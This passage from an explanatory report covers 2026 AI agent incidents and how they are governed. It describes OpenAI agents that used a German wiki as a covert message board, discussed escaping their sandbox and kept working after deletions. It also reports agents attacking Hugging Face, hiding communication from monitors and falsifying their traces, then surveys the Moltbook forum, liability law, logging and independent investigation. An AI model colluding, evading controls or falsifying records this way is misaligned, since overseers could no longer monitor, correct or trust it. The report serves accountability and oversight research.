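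The researchers at collusion.wiki argue that the agents were internal because running so many for six weeks would have been expensive, their tasks don't match any public test the researchers could find, and the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked the attempted attacks on the wiki. This evidence makes it less likely that a customer ran the agents, but it doesn't rule out a customer with a large budget and its own private test.

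They also found visits that seemed to come from OpenAI's staff. Thirteen addresses belonged to blocks registered to the company, and another 42 had similar browsing patterns, a less certain way to identify employees. The first visits came on June 21, a day before the agents stopped. This timing suggests OpenAI found the posts and intervened. It is weaker evidence that the agents were internal, since the company might have visited the wiki before cutting off a customer that was misusing its models.

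Taken together, the evidence made OpenAI by far the most likely operator, and the company soon confirmed that it was.

### What OpenAI confirmed

Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, on September 4. OpenAI told them that it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. The next day, it acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX reports in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* that OpenAI confirmed only that the agents were its own and did not comment on the researchers' other findings.

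Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say when it learned of the posts. The staff visits suggest that some employees knew in June. People familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago", which suggests a later date. Both could be true if some employees knew before officials did. In the case of the July board, responders knew about the channel before the responsible leaders understood its importance. The visits don't show who told whom within OpenAI.

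OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on cases in which models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. One case involved models that used software repositories or websites to communicate. OpenAI said that the reports were not a complete list and should not be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

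### The search for other sites

Other people soon began to look for more posts. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search the web for similar names and phrases. He belongs to a group of volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company.

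This method finds agents that write like those on the German wiki. It would miss agents that chose ordinary usernames or wrote in another style, and it could pick up people who imitated the published posts. The number of sites found is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, also had trouble attributing agent activity. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had obtained non-public information from the commission or changed its systems. Transluce had found activity on other government sites, but told CBS News that some of it was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI" (*OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*).

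A website's operator has server records that volunteers can't see. According to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, a blog post by an AI consultant (Januschewsky, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent the foundation's servers millions of requests. But an operator sees only what reaches its own servers, so it can't follow an agent from one site to the next.

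### Moltbook: a network built for agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, modelled it on Reddit. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run an agent on their own computer and wakes it at regular intervals. Owners could give their agents a personality, a goal or the exact words to post.

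Within days, Moltbook reported about 1.5 million registered agents. In *Hacking Moltbook*, Gal Nagli (2026) of the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The site did not check whether an account belonged to an AI system, so a person could post as an agent. One owner could also register a huge number of accounts.

Nagli also found that a badly configured database let outsiders read private messages and the access tokens of the registered agents. An access token works like a password, so anyone who had one could post as that agent. Outsiders could also change existing posts, which could have misled every agent that read them. Moltbook closed these gaps soon after Wiz reported them, but the agent named on a post from the first days may not have written it.

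Far fewer agents were active than registered. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) covers about 46,000 active agents, 3 per cent of the 1.5 million registered. As in human forums, a small share of posts attracted much of the attention, and interest in a post faded with time.

### Who replied on Moltbook, and what spread

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (David Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The agents seemed closely connected, with an average of about three steps between any two. But they rarely held conversations, and 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply.

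About a third of the messages were exact copies of a few texts. Agents may have copied these from one another, or one owner could have programmed many accounts to post the same words, and the posts would look the same in both cases.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied influence through changes in agents' writing over time. Agents adapted very little to those they interacted with, and none had a lasting influence over the rest. Li and colleagues attributed this partly to the lack of a shared social memory. Posts stayed on the site, but agents apparently did not build on them together.

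Some of the most widely shared posts seemed to show agents founding a religion or turning against people. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used OpenClaw's regular schedule to look for human involvement. An agent that posts only when the program wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who steps in makes the intervals irregular. None of the viral episodes Li examined started with an account clearly acting on its own. Li also found that four accounts posted roughly a third of all comments, seconds apart, until Moltbook intervened.

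The timing test can't fully separate agents' actions from their owners'. If an owner told an agent to promote a religion and then left it alone, its posts would still appear at regular intervals. A slow computer or a failed connection could make an independent agent's posts irregular. The test is better at finding owners who step in repeatedly than owners who only wrote the original instructions.

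### Why similar reach had different effects

| | German wiki | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the site | Notes for programmers | Posts by AI agents |
| Permission to post | OpenAI did not intend its agents to write there | Owners registered their agents |
| Agents' tasks | Timed research, often with identical questions | Varied, set by each owner |
| Signs of influence | Agents shared answers and reported using posted methods | Many copied texts, but little change in how agents wrote |
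| Operator | OpenAI, by its own confirmation | About 17,000 owners, mostly unknown to readers |

A post on either site could reach every agent that visited. Moltbook had far more accounts, but the evidence that agents used what they read is stronger for the wiki. One likely reason is that a wiki post could answer the exact question another agent was about to face, while a Moltbook post rarely helped with a reader's task. In terms of the spreading models, the wiki appears to have had fewer contacts but a much higher passing rate.

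This comparison is rough because the studies measured different things. The wiki researchers read messages in which agents discussed their work, while the Moltbook studies mostly used statistics on replies and wording. Some Moltbook agents may have acted on a post without mentioning it, perhaps by changing a file on their owner's computer.

The sites also raise different problems for accountability. Once OpenAI had confirmed that it ran the wiki agents, it was clear which company was responsible for them, even though nobody outside the company could match a post to a particular run. Moltbook could link many accounts to an owner, but its readers could not. Even when the owner is known, it can still be unclear whether the owner, the agent or someone with a stolen token wrote a post.

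### Motives and instructions

Neither site showed the agents' instructions or reasoning. The researchers at collusion.wiki say they saw neither, and they don't know whether the task was part of training or a test. Early reports differed on what kind of task it was. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described it as probably a test of hacking ability, apparently because the agents discussed how to escape their restrictions. But the questions the agents posted suggest that the task was ordinary web research.

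Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who reviewed some of the messages, compared the agents to an underground network "hell-bent on achieving a task or mission". The messages do show persistence, especially after the moderator began to delete pages. But an agent may make a backup because it wants the group to survive, because it needs one answer, or because another agent asked it to, and the edit alone would not show which. Even the investigators of the July board, who could read the agents' reasoning, could only label motives approximately.

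Outsiders may also have less to observe in future. On October 23, OpenAI said it would no longer allow its frontier models to access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This should keep agents in training from using public wikis as message boards. But if they find another channel within OpenAI's own network, as the July agents did, outside researchers won't be able to see it.

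## Legal and institutional analysis: who answers for what a network of agents does

One company ran all the agents on the German wiki. When agents from several companies work on one task, each company controls and sees only its own agents. Someone who is harmed may not know which companies took part.

### Three tiers of common governance

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent networks by the least governance that any two of their agents have in common. Australia's industry department funded the study and published it that August, but the study doesn't commit the government to any policy.

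Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment and accept common rules, set either by agreement among themselves or by a platform. In open environments, agents interact through public infrastructure such as the web, and nobody governs all of them.

One of the study's examples, a coffee order, shows how the available controls change. Suppose a café chain's purchasing agent sends a form that lists the item as coffee, the delivery date as 03-07-2026 and the quantity as 18. The chain wants 18 bags on March 7, but the agent that receives the form reads it as 18 crates on July 3. If a crate holds 12 bags, the chain will get 216 bags, 118 days late.

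If the receiving agent runs the chain's own warehouse, the chain can take the coffee back and fix all of this itself. It can require a unit for every quantity and a single date format, and have software reject incomplete forms. It can also give each running agent an identifier linked to a named employee, log the whole sequence of actions, and limit the permissions one agent passes to another.

Now suppose the receiving agent belongs to a separate supplier, and both companies trade through a marketplace. The chain can't redesign the supplier's agent or read its logs. The marketplace can require a common form, but that alone would not have prevented the mistake, because both agents used the same valid form. The companies also need an agreement that defines the terms, sets a cancellation period and establishes how to settle disputes.

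Each company keeps its own records, so an investigator may be unable to link them. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system and a tamper-evident log in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. A company that later gives a different account would contradict its own signed record, although the signature doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

In an open environment, the purchasing agent might find an unknown supplier's agent through a web search. The chain can still treat everything the supplier's agent sends as untrusted, restrict its own agent to approved services and have a person approve large orders. Further safeguards depend on voluntary standards and public infrastructure, which no single buyer can provide.

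| Tier | Who defines "18" and "03-07" | Who holds the records | Who can reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The chain | The chain | The chain |
| Federated | The marketplace, or the companies by agreement | Each company, plus a shared log if they have set one up | The supplier, or whoever settles disputes under the agreement |
| Open | Nobody, unless both sides follow a voluntary standard | Each side, possibly under an unverified name | The supplier, if the chain can find it, or a court |

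The tiers don't depend on the number of agents. Two agents that belong to strangers are in an open environment, whereas OpenAI governed all 1,200 agents on its July message board. A network can change tier without its operator noticing, for instance when a supplier replaces a sales clerk with an agent, or when an agent follows a link to an outside service.

Much of this is still untested. In consultations with companies, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately in mid-2026. Walmart, for example, uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people. Reid and colleagues are also too hopeful about attribution. They treat the difficulty of finding the decisive step as a problem that better record-keeping would solve, but automated methods often chose the wrong step even when given complete records.

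### What identifiers, monitoring and logs would record

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to find out who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. It presents these as options for further study and does not call for immediate adoption.

An agent identifier shows that an AI agent took part in an interaction, and it may specify which running copy was involved. Designers also have to decide which outputs carry the identifier and who can see it. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a card that could list the agent's user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it as a service), its permissions, and whether another agent started it.

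Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can flag or block them, without having to store anything. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, because it has to decide at once. A monitor that combines data from many agents could also detect patterns, such as prices rising together, in actions that look harmless individually.

Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. A deployer can log everything that enters or leaves its agent, while a tool provider can log only the requests to its tool. Some harm appears late, and a new agent may continue from an old one's memory, so the logs may have to outlast the agent they describe.

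Applied to the coffee order, the measures would record different things.

| Measure | What to record at the handover | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which running agent sent the order and which received it, the company behind each, and who authorised the purchase | A misunderstanding between two properly identified agents |
| Real-time monitoring | Which rule the software checked, the result, and who approved any exception | A valid date that the supplier's agent reads the wrong way round |
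| Activity log | The exact message as sent and as received, the time, and how each agent interpreted it | A stated interpretation that differs from what the agent acted on |

Both companies' logs would contain the same three fields, so comparing the messages would reveal nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as what it received.

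Developers have since built parts of all three measures, including A2A's agent cards and the gateway checks in the Model Context Protocol. Anita Srinivasan lists further work in a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog. OpenTelemetry, an open project for tracing what software does, has published standard ways to record agents' actions and tool calls. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, with identity as a core priority, and a group at the web standards body W3C is working on agent identity.

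Companies that adopt AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for agents, must log the full sequence of agents' actions. AI developers also monitor agents inside their own companies. According to METR's *Updates*, METR staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring system and another three testing OpenAI's, the latter with an employee of Redwood Research, and found new vulnerabilities in both. Each of these systems covers only one company's agents, so they don't produce the joint record needed for a handover between companies.

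Shared memory creates a further gap, because an entry on a common board may have 1,199 readers its writer never chose. A rule that required a record of every handover would miss those readers unless it also counted each reading. The number of records would then depend on both how many entries agents write and how many agents can read each one.

### The chain from developer to deployer to user

Most proposals for AI liability assume a short chain. A developer builds an AI system, a deployer offers it as a service, and a user gives it a task. If the system causes harm, the law has to divide responsibility among these three.

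Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply US law to this chain. They start from the relationship between a principal, the person or company that delegates a task, and the agent that carries it out. Software has features of both a product and a service, and its classification affects what an injured person must prove. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim against any company in its supply chain, usually without proving carelessness, which is called strict liability. Someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the provider did not take reasonable care.

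The principal may also be liable on several grounds. The café chain could be liable for negligent selection if it chose a purchasing agent without checking whether it handled units correctly, and for negligent supervision if it never looked at the orders. Under vicarious liability, a principal answers for what its agent did within the scope of the job, even if the principal was careful. When an AI agent chooses other agents for parts of a task, Gabison and Xian think a claim against the principal is more likely to succeed for negligent supervision than for negligent selection. A company that lets its agent recruit others would then have to supervise agents it never chose.

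These rules developed for human agents, who agree to act for someone and can face consequences for doing it badly. Current AI agents can't agree to this, which is one reason some scholars prefer strict product liability. Developers object that they can't foresee how customers will use their agents, and so can't estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian want developers and users to divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable by default. Such a contract could settle how the café chain and its software supplier divide the cost, but it would not normally bind an injured customer who never signed it.

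### When a claimant has no handover records

Srinivasan argues that networks of agents from different companies break this short chain. An orchestrator may choose other companies' agents while it runs, so no person approved that combination. US product law's special rules for makers of component parts assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance. Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's actions, but the deployer may not know which agents took part.

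California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't specify how to divide responsibility when several companies' systems interact. Without a record of what passed between the agents, Srinivasan writes, a claimant finds it nearly impossible to show which one caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the blame.

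The pesto case is a good test of this argument. Suppose the restaurant's orchestrator comes from one company, the researcher agent from a second and the verifier from a third. The guest eats the pesto, falls ill and loses $30,000. The guest would probably sue the restaurant first, because it said the dish was safe and the guest wouldn't need agent logs to make this claim. The restaurant would then need the logs to recover its costs from the three companies.

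If the guest sued the three companies directly, the result would depend on the rule for dividing damages. If each company owed only its own share, and the guest could prove only that the verifier's maker was 20 per cent responsible, the guest would get $6,000. Under joint and several liability, each company that contributed to the harm owes the whole amount, so the guest could collect $30,000 from one of them. That company would then have to recover the others' shares from them, so the defendants would need the detailed records more than the guest would.

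The guest would still have to show that each defendant contributed to the harm. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards the same man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court left it to each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. The man could identify both hunters and show that both had been careless, but someone harmed by a network of unknown agents may be unable to do either.

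Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still connect the harm to a defective product. That is fairly easy if one company sold the whole network, because the guest can point to the false answer the network gave. If three companies each supplied an agent, the guest has to show which agent was defective, and a log that contains only the verifier's "confirmed" may not be enough.

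So Srinivasan's argument is strongest when no single company stands between the network and the person harmed. Joint liability reduces the need to know exactly what each agent did, but the claimant must still know which companies took part. A reliable list of those companies may be more useful to the claimant than a complete log of messages sent under a shared login.

Srinivasan proposes a legal duty to log every handover, a standard identity for each agent that names its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. This would give claimants an obvious defendant and the developer a good reason to demand records from the makers of the other agents. But it could also make a careful developer pay for the mistakes of an agent it could not inspect.

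Tracing actions to individual agents matters less when one company runs them all. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other companies' systems without permission. It isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". To decide whether OpenAI is liable, the court probably won't need to know which of the roughly 700 agents did what.

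### What the law requires on logs and incident reports

The EU AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but they don't yet apply. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that entered into force on July 27 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, as the National Law Review reported that month.

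Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the most serious cases. Because this duty covers only high-risk systems, in practice it takes effect on the same dates as the rules for those systems. Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

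An agent that orders coffee would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 12 would not require a log of the order. Even for high-risk systems, the article doesn't mention handovers between agents or require two companies to keep matching records.

In the United States, the binding rules on incident reports come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in that affects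 only computers could therefore go unreported. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

Congress has not passed a law of this kind, though it has several bills before it. According to CFO Dive, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents and let the Commerce Department suspend a model it finds to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. After the Hugging Face attack, House members also proposed a power to halt AI models and mandatory security audits of the most powerful ones by accredited auditors, according to a Reuters report republished by Representative Lieu's office.

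### The case for independent investigation

Without such laws, AI companies largely decide which failures to investigate and what to tell the public, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its connection to the attack, METR published a proposal to change this. Companies would log every case in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or at least review investigations of the worst cases. METR had documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a report two months earlier.

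According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants an investigation to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wants investigators to look for the cause in the models' training and assess whether the company's planned fixes would address that cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete traces, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

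The August investigation fell well short of this plan, since the investigators had six days on site and couldn't run the main model. Two senators soon questioned its independence. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to information. Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" about the incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. The investigators had written that, apart from exceptions they identified, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

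On September 30, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, argued that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter also told the senators that agents often work too fast and produce too much for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked the government and companies to publish more about what the most advanced models can do, how well safeguards work and what incidents occur.

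Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Liability would give them a financial reason to prevent harm but could also make them more reluctant to disclose incidents that might lead to lawsuits. Blumenthal dismissed the safety pledge that the White House had called "morally binding", because companies could stop feeling bound by it. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

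Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, propose a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. With these powers, investigators would not have to negotiate which questions they may ask or which traces they may read.

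The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary reporting hub, modelled partly on a confidential scheme for reporting aviation safety problems. It would cover near misses as well as actual harm. Existing public databases leave out most near misses because they rely on incidents that have become public. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a similar argument for a central database, which could help companies find causes shared by several incidents.

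*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven design choices for these systems, including the policy goal, who reports, whether reporting is mandatory and whether reports can be anonymous. Confidential reports help engineers learn from mistakes, but an injured person can't use them to find out whom to sue. Aviation addresses this with both a confidential reporting scheme and separate investigators who have legal powers, and AI policy could do the same.

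### Privacy, cost, trade secrets and control of the data

The logs of an agent that books appointments, reads email and pays bills also reveal a lot about its user, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such logs for surveillance. They suggest collecting less data about low-risk activities, giving most parties only totals or records without names, and requiring a strong reason or a third party's approval before anyone sees a named person's data. Monitoring agents in real time without storing logs protects privacy better, but leaves investigators nothing to study if the monitor misses something.

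Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. At a million tokens each, the 1,300 traces in the August investigation would take up about five gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, but reading them would take one person decades. A company could keep full records but have people review only serious incidents and a sample of other runs. That would help establish afterwards what happened, but it would do little to stop harm in progress.

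Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the most useful records show how an agent interpreted a message, and companies may not want to reveal their agents' instructions or reasoning. At each handover, they could exchange signed digests of these records and keep the text private. If a dispute arose, a court-appointed expert could read the text and use the digest to check that nobody had changed it. This works only if each company recorded how its agent interpreted the message.

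Collecting everyone's logs in one place would give whoever holds them considerable power and would attract attackers. METR, which handles confidential data from AI companies, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which representatives accountable to users decide who may see the data. Each company could instead keep its own part of the signed log that Reid and colleagues describe. An investigator would then have to obtain records from every company involved, and one refusal could leave a gap at the handover in dispute.

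Monitoring can also make the records less reliable. Reid and colleagues warn that agents trained to score well with a monitor may learn to hide what they communicate, and recommend keeping the monitor's scores out of training. Agents may also falsify parts of their own traces, as some did in July. METR argued in October that companies should therefore protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems.
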